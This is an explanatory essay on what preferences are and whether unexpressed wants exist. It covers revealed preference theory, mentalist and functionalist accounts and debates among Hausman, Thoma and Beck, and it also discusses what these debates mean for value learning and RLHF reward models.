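# What preferences are, and whether wants can be learned before anyone expresses them

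## What a preference is and what it means for one to be unexpressed

A preference is a comparative attitude in which a person ranks one thing above another. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy, some moral philosophers measure how well a life goes by how far it satisfies the person's preferences, and AI companies train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Writers in these fields disagree about what a preference is. Some treat it as a pattern in a person's choices, some as a state of mind that helps cause those choices, and others as a disposition, or a fact about what the person would choose if offered the options. The disagreement matters most for wants that nobody has voiced or acted on. On some accounts such a want can exist for years before anyone expresses it, while on others there may be no want until the person faces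 a choice or a question.

### Preference as a relation between options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and a person can prefer tea to coffee whether or not tea is the better drink. It is comparative because it involves two options. Logicians write $x \succcurlyeq y$ when a person considers x at least as good as y. The person strictly prefers x to y when $x \succcurlyeq y$ holds and $y \succcurlyeq x$ does not, and is indifferent when both hold. If neither holds, the person's ranking has a gap, which is different from indifference.

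A desire, by contrast, can have a single object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a woman who desires tea: she tends to make herself some, she likes the thought of it, and her mind keeps going back to it. She may still prefer coffee, since she may want that too, and want it more. A person can also prefer one option to another without desiring either, as when a patient prefers a painful operation to losing a leg. Preferences are connected to desires through the strength of those desires. On the usual account, one desire is stronger than another if the person would act on it when she could satisfy only one of them and everything else was equal.

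A preference also differs from a judgement about what is good for oneself. People prefer that a famine end, or that a forest outlive them, without expecting to gain anything. They also prefer staying on the sofa to going for a run, even when they think the run would do them more good.

The line between preference and choice is more contentious. A choice is an event, while someone's preference for trains over buses seems to persist while she is asleep. People have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery ticket wins. Choices also depend on beliefs, so a commuter who prefers the train will take the bus if she wrongly thinks the trains have stopped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists conclude that a preference is a kind of judgement that explains choices. In revealed preference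 theory, which is popular among economists, preferences in economics are instead only patterns in choice. Both camps can still distinguish a preference from a single purchase, because a pattern is more than any one choice.

### The standard assumptions and the utility function

Economic theory usually makes four assumptions about a person's preferences:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
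- Transitivity: if the person prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z.
- Context independence: whether she prefers x to y does not change with the setting or with the other options on offer.
- Stability: her preferences stay much the same over the period that the economist is studying.

These rules are idealisations, and real people break all of them. Someone may have no ranking between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. A polite guest turns down the last apple in the bowl but would take the apple if there were also an orange. Transitivity, which in its full form also covers indifference, fails in a well-known example with a thousand cups of coffee, each holding one more grain of sugar than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.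 Someone who breaks these rules still has preferences, but they don't form a ranking that fits the standard mathematics.

The central tool of that mathematics is the utility function, which gives each option a number so that $u(x) \geq u(y)$ exactly when $x \succcurlyeq y$. For a finite set of options, one exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. In this simplest form, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking of three holidays just as well as 1, 50 and 51.

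Measuring the strength of a preference takes an extra step, which Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out using lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory illustrates it with someone who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, whose odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0 = 0.75$. A scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and carry the same information. The method assumes that she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. It also gives no way to compare people, since two travellers can share all these numbers even if one would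 love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities.

Earlier economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure and derived preferences from it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Preferences then became basic, and utility became a numerical description of them. A utility function therefore presupposes a ranking to describe. If a person has not ranked some pairs of options, no single set of numbers can match their ranking exactly, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Any numbers assigned anyway will also rank the pairs that the person never ranked.

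### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Three imaginary people make it easier to compare the accounts. None of them has expressed the want in question, either in words or through a choice.

Ana has long wanted the window seat rather than the aisle. She has told no one, and nothing she has done has shown it.

Ben has never thought about whether he would like a skydiving trip as a gift. He is afraid of heights, so he would refuse however anyone phrased the offer.

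Suppose Chloe has never thought about which of two unfamiliar medical treatments she wants, and her answer would depend on the wording. If the doctor said that the first treatment had a 90 per cent survival rate, she would pick it. If the doctor said instead that 10 per cent of patients given it died, she would pick the second. The facts are the same, and only the frame, the way the doctor presents the options, differs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this contrast among the classic findings on how wording changes choices.

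Philosophers would call Ana's want a standing desire, one that can last for months without affecting what she thinks, feels or does. Some deny that standing desires are real desires and regard them as mere dispositions to generate desires. If they are right, then Ana, when she has no flight in view, is closer to Ben than she seemed, because each of them has only a readiness to react in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire gives a reason to resist this view: standing desires explain things. For example, a woman notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter because she already wanted to know what tea was available. Ana's want could likewise explain why her eye goes to the window seats on a seating plan. That is some evidence that she had the want beforehand, though a defender of the dispositional view can say that the real explanation is whatever underlies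 the disposition.

Ben's friends may have seen him refuse to climb a ladder. The refusal shows his fear, which is good evidence of how he would react to the gift, but he has not expressed a view about skydiving because he has never had one in mind. The accounts differ on whether his fear already amounts to a preference for some other present.

### Whether the want exists and whether anyone could know it

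Whether an unexpressed want exists is a different question from whether anyone could know about it, though the two are easy to confuse.

Whether a prediction succeeds or fails does not prove whether there was a want to discover. Ana could keep quiet about window seats until she died and leave no trace from which anyone could work out her preference, but if preferences are states of mind, she would still have had it. A doctor who knows exactly how Chloe responds to wording could predict her answer every time by deciding which description to read out. The doctor would know how she reacts to descriptions, but this does not show that she preferred either treatment before the doctor spoke. With Ben, the prediction holds under every wording, so it is much more tempting to say that the friend who foresees his refusal has learned something about what he wants. That claim still needs an argument,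 since the friend directly knows only about a fear and a future refusal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences similarly distinguishes two kinds of apparent gap in a ranking. Sometimes a full ranking lies behind the apparent gap, and observation, introspection or inference could uncover it. In other cases, it is undetermined how the gap would be filled. A stranger wondering which seat Ana likes just doesn't know her preference. But there may be no fact about which treatment Chloe prefers, in which case no amount of knowledge would help.

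Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference, such as a question, a rating, a price or a forced choice. If the person already has the want, elicitation measures it, and a bad question measures it wrongly. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls it "an article of faith" that people hold reasonably well-defined values which careful questioning can bring out. If the person has no prior want, careful questioning will still produce an answer, and it will look just like a measurement. This is especially hard to see with a forced choice. If preferences are simply patterns in choice, Chloe satisfies completeness automatically, because she has to pick one treatment or the other. But if they are judgements, her pick alone does not show that she had already made one.

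### Why existence matters for systems that learn from people

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people want from evidence about them, instead of giving it a fixed goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on fixed parameters, θ, that only the human observes. The game therefore assumes that the want already exists and that the robot's only difficulty is not knowing it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human has full information to make the game exponentially easier to solve. Ana fits the model well because she knows what she wants and the robot has to find out. Ben fits it less well because he has never considered whether he wants to skydive,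 and Chloe may not have a preference for the robot to learn.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of training language models on people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests, then collect human preferences between its answers, and finally train the model further towards the kinds of answers people preferred. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training.

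The link between the human judgements and the further training is a reward model, a second model that learns from the judgements to give any answer a score. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, says that the probability of a person preferring answer y to answer y′ for a request x depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

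Here r is the score, and σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of about 1.1 gives 75 per cent. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) states that recovering such a score function from the data depends on people's preferences actually arising from r.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes the game with θ, both assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Ghafouri and colleagues identify a more basic assumption in RLHF, that each person has a preference about the answer in front of them at all. They accept that this is plausible for many comparisons, particularly where one answer is clearly better, and worry mainly about ambiguous or value-laden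 ones. Lambert also lists among the method's assumptions "that human preferences exist in any form".

Chloe's case shows what can go wrong if the premise is false. Suppose many people like her compare an answer recommending the first treatment with one recommending the second. If half of them read the survival wording and half the mortality wording, and the reward model has no information about who read which, it will learn roughly equal scores for the two answers. It would learn the same from people who had weighed the treatments carefully and judged them equally good. If all the people like Chloe read the survival wording, it will learn a strong preference for the first treatment, and the scores won't show whether that preference is as settled as Ana's.

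## Preferences as patterns in what people choose

The simplest response to Chloe's case is to say that her preferences are just what she chooses. On this view, she has no earlier ranking for a question to distort, and a full record of her choices would be a full record of her preferences. In economics this approach is called revealed preference theory, and it began with Paul Samuelson. By 1938 Pareto and others had replaced amounts of pleasure with rankings, but rankings are no easier to observe. Samuelson wanted a theory of consumer demand that needed only prices and purchases. *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (Guala, 2019) quotes Samuelson describing this aim as "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

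### Samuelson's weak axiom

Suppose a shopper spends exactly £10 a week on bread and cheese, and an economist sees the prices and her purchases. If she buys basket A in a week when basket B would have cost £10 or less, she could have bought B but chose A. In the terms Samuelson adopted ten years later, she has revealed a preference for A over B. If B cost more than £10 that week, the economist can't tell from her purchase which basket she prefers.

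The weak axiom of revealed preference is a consistency condition on such purchases: someone who has revealed a preference for A over B never reveals one for B over A. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, express the underlying comparison in terms of cost. Let $p \cdot A$ stand for the total cost of basket A at prices p. If she buys A at prices p and a different basket, B, at prices q, the axiom requires that

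$$\text{if } p\cdot A \geq p\cdot B, \text{ then } q\cdot A > q\cdot B.$$

If she could have afforded B when she bought A, then she must have been unable to afford A when she bought B.

Basket A holds four loaves and two cheeses, and basket B holds two loaves and four cheeses. The table shows one first week and two possible second weeks.

| | Loaf | Cheese | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
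| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | £10 | £8 | A |
| Week 2, axiom satisfied | £3 | £1 | £14 | £10 | B |
| Week 2, axiom violated | £1 | £2 | £8 | £10 | B |

In week 1 she buys basket A although B would have left her £2 over, so she reveals a preference for A. If bread then rises to £3 and she buys B, she may still prefer A, because A now costs £14 and she has only £10. If bread instead falls to £1, cheese rises to £2, and she buys B even though A would have been cheaper, she has revealed a preference for each basket over the other.

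A utility function that fits her purchases has to give A a higher number than B because of week 1. If her purchases satisfy the axiom, any such pair of numbers will do, such as 2 and 1. If they violate it, week 2 also requires a higher number for B than for A, so no utility function can fit both weeks.

With three or more goods, a shopper can pass this test on every pair of baskets and still reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out such cycles of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Beck (2024) observes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that a programme that set out to rid economics of utility ended up with tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Samuelson seems to have accepted this. After Houthakker's result, he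 said he had always wanted a theory with the same empirical implications as the older one, and historians now dispute whether he was ever a committed behaviourist.

### Three things the name covers

Much of the argument about revealed preference theory goes wrong because people use the name for different things. Beck distinguishes three uses: a research programme, a claim about evidence, and a claim about what preferences are.

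The research programme consists of the methods just described and methods developed from them. Economists fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices from new sets of options. They can do this while holding almost any view of what preferences are.

According to the claim about evidence, economists should consider only choices, not surveys, brain scans or anything people say about what they like. This restriction seems odd, because economic models appear to describe beliefs and preferences, and what people say is often good evidence of both.

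A familiar claim about what preferences are is that they are only patterns in choice, so saying that a shopper prefers A to B adds nothing about her mind. Beck calls this a narrow behaviourism because it concerns only the economist's technical term. An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean that she likes it more. If the claim were true, it would lend support to the restriction on evidence, since economic models would not be about mental states, for which other evidence might be relevant. Its best-known recent defenders are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. According to Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021), they treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms.

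This claim about what preferences are is the one that bears on unexpressed wants, but the success of the research programme does not establish it. Afriat's theorem shows that consistent purchases can always be described as if the shopper were maximising something. That result holds whether or not she has a ranking in her head.

### The argument from belief

The bread and cheese example leaves out what the shopper believes. Samuelson could leave it out too, because his theory was about consumers who know exactly what is on offer and what it costs. Guala shows what happens without that assumption, using two men who go out for pizza. The argument runs as follows:

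1. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli. He believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli.
2. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli to Vesuvio. He believes that both are open, and he goes to Bella Napoli.
3. Tony and Vincent have made the same choice, although their preferences are opposite.
4. If preferences were nothing more than choices, people who made the same choice would have the same preference.
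5. Preferences are therefore something more than choices.

A behaviourist will object to the first two premises because they credit the men with preferences that their choices do not show. She can also object to the fourth, because her view is about patterns and one dinner is not a pattern. Over a month, the economist will see Tony go to Vesuvio on some nights and Vincent never go.

Watching for longer helps only if the economist knows which nights to compare. Tony's trips to Bella Napoli fit a steady preference for Vesuvio if he thought Vesuvio was closed on those nights, and a changeable taste in pizza if he thought it was open. To decide between these, the economist needs to know what Tony believed, but she can work out his beliefs from his behaviour only if she already knows what he prefers. Guala concludes that the behaviourist's reasoning is circular. She can avoid this by taking beliefs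 as given, but beliefs are the kind of psychological state she was trying to do without.

Ignoring beliefs also produces bad predictions. Beck borrows the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. Someone who concludes that Sam prefers spoonfuls of wasabi will be wrong about what Sam does next. In models of choice under uncertainty, economists themselves represent beliefs as probabilities and preferences as utilities. If the utilities only recorded choices, they would already contain all the model's information about choice, and the probabilities would be redundant.

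### Whether a pattern can cause the choices in it

The second standard objection is that economists often say people choose as they do because of their preferences, but a choice cannot cause itself. If a diner's preference for the vegetarian dish just is her choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Treating her preference as a pattern in her choices has the same problem, because a pattern cannot cause the choices that make it up.

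One answer is that earlier choices can cause later ones. On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. Beck tests the idea on a woman who chooses coffee over tea, and then chooses a ticket that wins her coffee if a coin lands heads over one that wins her tea on heads. Under expected utility theory, if she prefers the coffee, she should prefer the coffee ticket. The behaviourist has to say that the first choice causes the second. But if an intervention changed only the first choice, by somehow making her hand land on the tea, she would presumably still take the coffee ticket. Both choices come from whatever in her favours coffee, and that is a much better candidate for the preference than the movement of her hand.

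The behaviourist could instead treat a preference as a list of claims about what the person chooses in each context, and say that the context causes the choice. Beck grants that this sometimes works, but thinks it handles another of Guala's examples badly. Tony and Vincent both decline to give money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give, and is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vincent hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else did. Tony's regret is evidence that he would contribute if his neighbours did, and it is available before anyone has seen him do so. If preferences help cause choices and also affect feelings, that explains why regret is evidence of what he would choose. A behaviourist can observe afterwards that people who felt regret gave when others did, but has no ready explanation of why anyone should have expected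 this.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, instead rejects the view of explanation behind the objection. On a unificationist view, to explain something is to fit it into a pattern that also covers many other things. A pattern that covers hundreds of other meals could then explain tonight's vegetarian dinner without causing anything. This answers the charge of circularity, because describing hundreds of meals does more than restate one. But it also gives up the ordinary idea that the diner's preference made a difference to what she ordered.

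### Thoma's defence

The philosopher Johanna Thoma replies to the argument from belief in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020). She accepts that economists cannot avoid mentioning beliefs, but argues that they need beliefs only to describe the options, and that a person's preferences among those options can still consist only in what the person chooses. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism.

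Beck places two conditions on a description of a person's options. It should be consistent with what the person believes about her possible actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent with each other. It should also include any feature of the situation for which, in some case, the person's choice would depend on whether she believed the feature was present.

This removes the third premise of the pizzeria argument. Tony is choosing between dinner at Bella Napoli and no dinner at Vesuvio, which is locked, while Vincent is choosing between two dinners. They go to the same restaurant but make different choices, so there is no reason to assign them the same preference. The economist cannot learn from Tony's choice how he ranks the two pizzas. The drawback is that nobody can tell what a person has chosen just by watching where he goes.

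Guala's complaint that including beliefs abandons the behaviourist's original goal has less force against this version. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) presents the theory's main attraction as letting economists ignore the mechanism behind a choice, and treats a general behaviourism about the mind as outdated. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If a preference is a pattern in choices, the same theory can cover all consistent choices, and economists need not wait for psychologists to agree.

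These advantages are real, but behaviourism isn't the only view that has them. Beck points out that someone can regard preferences as mental states, identify them by what they do, and still say no more than a behaviourist about how the brain does it. Moscati agrees with Thoma that leaving the mechanism in a black box has benefits, but objects that she does not weigh them against the benefits of opening it. Beck's version of a coffee example suggests what those benefits might be. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, and an economist happens to see her only on ordinary days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observation. It summarises her observed choices accurately but misdescribes what produces them, so it will wrongly predict that she drinks coffee before her next important meeting.

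### Beck's reply

Beck's main objection is to Thoma's second condition. Tony has many beliefs about Pizza Vesuvio, including what colour its door is. Thoma says economists should include "closed" in the description of his options and leave out the door's colour, because only "closed" makes a difference to where he goes. Beck asks why it makes a difference, and the natural answer is that Tony wants dinner and does not care about doors. So the features that pass Thoma's test are the ones that matter to his motives.

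Other philosophers had already proposed describing options by the features that a person's preferences depend on. Beck argues that if Thoma's condition selects the same features, then her proposal is the same as theirs. Thoma set out to describe options using beliefs alone, but her descriptions would then also rely on information about preferences.

This is a good objection to the claim that beliefs are enough, but it does not quite show that Thoma needs to know about motives. An economist could discover what affects Tony's choices by trial and error. She could tell him one night that Vesuvio has reopened and another night that it has a new green door, and see which news changes where he eats. She would learn that his choice depends on whether the restaurant is open and not on the color of its door, without any theory of why. Beck can reply that Tony's motives still explain the results, which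 is probably true, but Thoma's purpose was to leave that explanation to someone else.

The trial-and-error defence depends on having past choices to learn from. If a person has never faced the choice, or anything much like it, the economist has no results to show which features matter, so she has to guess what the person cares about. Thoma's position is therefore strongest for habitual consumers with long records and weakest for wants that nobody has expressed.

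### Outcomes that nobody chooses between

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics and persistent critic of revealed preference theory, argues that tying preference to choice would make game theory impossible. For example, a woman might be deciding whether to open a café opposite an established one. If she opens, her rival will either start a price war or share the trade. Her decision depends on how much worse a price war would be for her than sharing, and on what she expects the rival to do. But she never chooses between the two, because the rival makes that choice. If people have preferences only between things they choose between, she has no preference between a price war and sharing, and an economist cannot fill in the payoffs that define the game.

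The same goes for preferences about who wins an election or whether a hurricane strikes, two of the examples in Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. A voter chooses only how to mark the ballot, not who wins. Moscati notes that other critics have made a similar point against Gul and Pesendorfer, whose own model of temptation relies on preferences between situations that the person cannot choose.

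The usual solution is to count hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. Gul and Pesendorfer's definition already does this, since it concerns what a person would choose "given the opportunity". This changes the theory considerably, because no record of purchases contains the choices people would have made.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe without hypothetical choices

If only actual choices count, the theory has trouble with all three people from the start. Suppose that airlines have always assigned Ana her seat, that nobody has offered Ben a skydiving trip, and that Chloe has not yet seen the doctor. There are two natural ways to define a preference for x over y in terms of what someone has done:

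- She has chosen x when y was available.
- She has never chosen y when x was available.

On the first definition, none of the three has the relevant preference. Ana has never picked a window seat over an aisle seat, so she does not prefer the window, however long she has wanted it. She would acquire that preference only when she first chose a window seat on a seating plan. This seems plainly wrong for Ana. It is believable for Chloe, who may well have no view until the doctor speaks, but the definition gives no way to distinguish the two cases.

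The second definition has the opposite fault. Ana has never chosen a seat, so she has never chosen an aisle seat when a window seat was available, and she counts as preferring the window. That is correct, but she has also never chosen a window seat when an aisle seat was available, so she counts as preferring the aisle too. Ben likewise counts as preferring the skydiving trip to a dinner and the dinner to the skydiving trip. An economist who reports only one preference from each pair has picked it arbitrarily. Weakening the definition, so that never having chosen y over x means only that x is at least as good, does not help. Everyone would then be indifferent between any two things they had never had to choose between, but Ana is not indifferent about where she sits.

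An economist might try to fill Ben's gap with the research programme's methods, by fitting a utility function to his past refusals of ladders and balconies. The function could well give skydiving a low score, and that forecast would probably be right. But if preferences are patterns in actual choices, the score only predicts a preference that Ben will have once he refuses the trip. To say that he already has the preference, the economist must accept that his past refusals are evidence of a lasting feature of Ben, such as his fear.

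If Chloe's pick changes with the wording, she has chosen each treatment when the other was available, which is the same kind of inconsistency as the shopper's in the second version of week 2. Thoma's conditions can remove this inconsistency by including the wording in the description of her options, since it affects what she chooses. "The first treatment, described by its survival rate" is then a different option from the same treatment described by its death rate. This makes her choices consistent, but they reveal a separate preference under each wording and none between the treatments themselves.

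## Preferences as states of mind

Ana wants the window seat, although nothing in her past choices shows it. Mentalists say this is possible because a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices and can exist before it has caused any. They take the phrase "revealed preference" literally and treat what a person buys as evidence of what she prefers. But they disagree about what kind of state a preference is. Some think it is an evaluation the person has made, and others think it is anything inside her that motivates her choices. The difference hardly matters for Ana, but it matters for Ben, who has never thought about skydiving. He hasn't evaluated it, so he could already have a preference about it only on the second view.

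### Hausman's total subjective comparative evaluations

In his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman argues that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. An evaluation, in this sense, is a ranking that influences what the person chooses. It is subjective because the person ranks the options as she understands them, and she may be mistaken. Decancq (2013), reviewing the book in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, highlights Hausman's example of Romeo, who would prefer a life with Juliet but takes poison because he thinks she is dead.

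A total evaluation, in Hausman's sense, includes everything that a person regards as relevant to a choice. In everyday speech, preferences compete with other motives, as when a woman says that she would have preferred to stay at home but had promised to help her sister move. In Hausman's sense she preferred to help, because her total evaluation included the promise. Ranking the two afternoons only by how much she would enjoy them would be a partial evaluation.

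Hausman bases this requirement on how economists use preferences. He finds that, besides completeness, transitivity, context independence and stability, they assume that preferences determine choices, so that someone who knows which options are available never picks one while preferring another. If a promise could change what people do without changing what they prefer, this assumption would be false. Everything that affects a choice, apart from the person's beliefs and the limits on what she can do, must therefore affect it through her preferences.

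A person can make a total evaluation without much thought. Some of the book's wording suggested otherwise, since it described a complete and transitive ranking as a "remarkable intellectual achievement". *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2024) is clearer that the difficulty lies in ranking every possible option consistently. No one can do that, so economists who assume such a ranking are idealising. But a person can make a total evaluation of just two options, even on a whim. She may overlook important facts and change her mind as soon as she thinks again. A diner who orders the bisque because she likes the word has made a total evaluation, provided that nothing else about the menu mattered to her.

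Hausman also distinguishes people's preferences between the options in front of them, which he calls final preferences, from their preferences about the properties and consequences of those options, which he calls distal. A voter's final preference for marking one box comes from her distal preference about who governs, together with her beliefs about what her vote will do. Decancq objects that this only moves the problem back a step, since the distal preferences need explaining too. That is fair, but the distinction still shows how someone could have all the distal preferences and beliefs needed to form a final preference without having combined them.

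### Dietrich and List's functionalism

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) start from the role preferences play. Beliefs represent the world as a person takes it to be, and preferences motivate her actions. In their example, Franz leaves his office for Starbucks because he prefers to drink coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and the office has none. According to functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by their causes and effects, Franz's preference is whatever in him combines with that belief to make him leave. It could be made of different things, just as a mousetrap can use a spring or glue. Dietrich and List's argument needs only the weaker claim that playing this role is a good sign of a mental state, even if there is more to being one.

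They argue that such states are real by comparing economics with physics. The standard theory of particle physics required the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one. Scientists normally accept what their best theories require, at least provisionally, unless they have reason to doubt the theories. Almost every theory in microeconomics includes something that plays the role of preferences. So if economics is a normal science, economists should treat preferences as real.

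This conclusion would hold even if choices were the only evidence economists could use. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about the people who cooked with them. Similarly, an economist could study only purchases and still have a theory about minds.

A behaviourist can reply that she accepts the economic theories because they predict purchases, and that they are only about purchases. Dietrich and List concede that the disagreement matters little in the simplest case, where there is no uncertainty and a person's choices are perfectly consistent. Exactly one ranking then fits the choices, and it adds no information to them.

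Whether preferences are states of mind matters much more when several explanations fit the same choices. Dietrich and List take an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest can have a large, a medium or a small apple. She picks the medium one, although at home she would take the largest. When only the medium and small apples are left, she picks the small one. She may have intricate preferences about eating apples in company, or she may just like big apples and follow a rule against taking the biggest. Both explanations predict the same choices at this party. A mentalist thinks one of them can be right and the other wrong, and can look for further evidence by asking the guest, watching her in new situations, or perhaps measuring her brain activity. If the guest only ever ate apples in company, her liking for large ones might never show in her choices, but it could still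 be real.

### Background wants and present wants

Most of the time, Ana isn't thinking about window seats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire contrasts standing desires like hers with occurrent desires, which are currently affecting the person's mind. People don't always act on their occurrent desires. Someone who is up and making breakfast can still be longing for bed. Occurrent desires can also be unconscious, as when a person clumsily breaks an inkstand because he wants a new one but isn't aware of wanting it. In *Occurrent states*, Bartlett (2018) also rejects the common assumption that occurrent states are the same as conscious states, and proposes that they are states that are active.

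When Ana falls asleep, her want becomes inactive, but she still has it, just as she still knows her date of birth. It becomes active again when she opens a seating plan and looks for the windows. Mentalists of both kinds can accept this. If a preference is an evaluation, Ana made hers long ago and has kept it. If a preference is whatever motivates choices, the state that will motivate hers is still there. The most widely held theory of desire also implies that she keeps her want, because it treats a desire for something as a disposition to do whatever one believes would bring it about, and people keep such dispositions while they sleep.

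Some philosophers see a standing desire as only a disposition to generate desires. The Stanford entry replies that whatever underlies the disposition is better described as the desire itself, because this fits how people ordinarily think about minds. That won't persuade someone who believes ordinary thinking is mistaken here. Functionalists have a stronger reason to agree with the entry, since for them a state that explains why Ana looks for the windows already plays part of the role of a desire.

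### Thoma's coffee and tea

Thoma accepts that people have wants like Ana's, but argues that these are not the preferences that appear in decision theory. Beck adapted the coffee example from one Thoma gives about her own mornings. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one day and tea the next, with both in the kitchen each time. He can easily explain the switch. She prefers the taste of coffee, but she had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

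The flatmate has more trouble when he tries to write a consistent ranking. If the only options are "coffee" and "tea", she seems to have ranked each above the other. He can't call her indifferent, because he knows that on each day she would have stuck with her choice even if she'd had to hunt for the packet. So he has to describe the options more finely, separating coffee before a meeting from coffee on a free morning. To cover her other mornings, he also has to include whether she is late, how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

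If the preferences in decision theory are states of mind, Thoma must have preferences between these elaborate options. She doubts that she does. On an ordinary morning she is tired, thinks only of delicious coffee, and makes some. She has never considered the option of coffee on a day with no meeting, plenty of time and enough milk. Yet she would have made tea if there had been a meeting, so her choices are consistent across the elaborate options even though she never formed preferences between them.

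Thoma finds support for this in psychology. In one model she cites, decision field theory, a person attends to one feature of an option at a time, keeps a running evaluation, and decides once it passes a threshold. The person may decide before thinking about many of the features that could have mattered. Thoma also cites evidence that people typically make up their preferences on the spot when researchers ask for them, unless the options are very simple.

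Such fine preferences also don't explain much. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one picture card for another and, when an adult asks why, says that she preferred it. The adult wanted to know whether the card completes a set, helps in a game or is just prettier. A useful explanation would give a coarser attitude, such as liking pretty cards, that also applies to many other choices. Thoma concludes that decision theory's preferences are best understood as descriptions of choices, from which an observer can infer the coarser attitudes.

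A mentalist might object that Thoma's choices could not be so consistent unless something weighed taste against nerves. Thoma replies that habit or evolution could have produced the consistency without conscious weighing. If the weighing is unconscious, it could lead directly to a choice, and adding a preference between the weighing and the choice would explain nothing more.

Beck answers that the whole mechanism behind her choices can be the preference. It leads her to coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, so it is sensitive to all the details the flatmate had to list. For a functionalist, it can be a preference even though she is unaware of much of it and the part that responds to meetings is inactive this morning. Beck also thinks that Thoma's complaint about explanation would apply even if she had deliberately formed the fine-grained preference, because "she chose coffee because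 she preferred it" would still explain little about one cup. Preferences explain more when they cover many choices, because they then rule out every mechanism that could have produced only some of those choices.

Beck's reply lets us treat the preferences in economic models as mental states, but it makes the idea of a preference very broad, because most people have some mechanism that would settle almost any choice they faced. A functionalist who doesn't want to say that everyone has a preference about everything has to require more than a mechanism that produces a choice. The mechanism should also favour one option over the other fairly consistently.

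Hausman gives a different reply. He agrees that everyday preferences are coarse, but denies that a mentalist has to believe in perfectly fine ones. Context independence is an idealisation, and is harmless when the context doesn't vary in ways that matter. The flatmate can add only the detail he needs, by separating mornings when nerves matter from mornings when they don't. His description will still be coarse, so he will be wrong about the calm morning when Thoma has a sore throat and drinks tea.

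Hausman adds that her choices are no more detailed than her states of mind, since all she does is drink coffee one day and tea the next. This is only partly convincing. She drinks each cup on a particular morning, so an economist can include that morning's details in the description of her choice without assuming that she thought about them. But to predict what she will drink next, the economist has to know which details matter, and Thoma's likes and worries are the best guide to that.

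### Whether economics needs a definition

In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), the economist and philosopher Erik Angner objects to the whole project of saying what preferences are. He argues that preferences in economics are not Hausman's evaluations and do not need an explicit definition of that kind. Similarly, a geometry textbook can state how points and lines are related, and prove theorems about them, without saying what a point is. Angner also argues that the leading post-war economists refused to explain preferences psychologically, and that cognitive science has largely refuted the idea that people make evaluations as demanding as Hausman's. He does credit Hausman with "a useful model of the theory".

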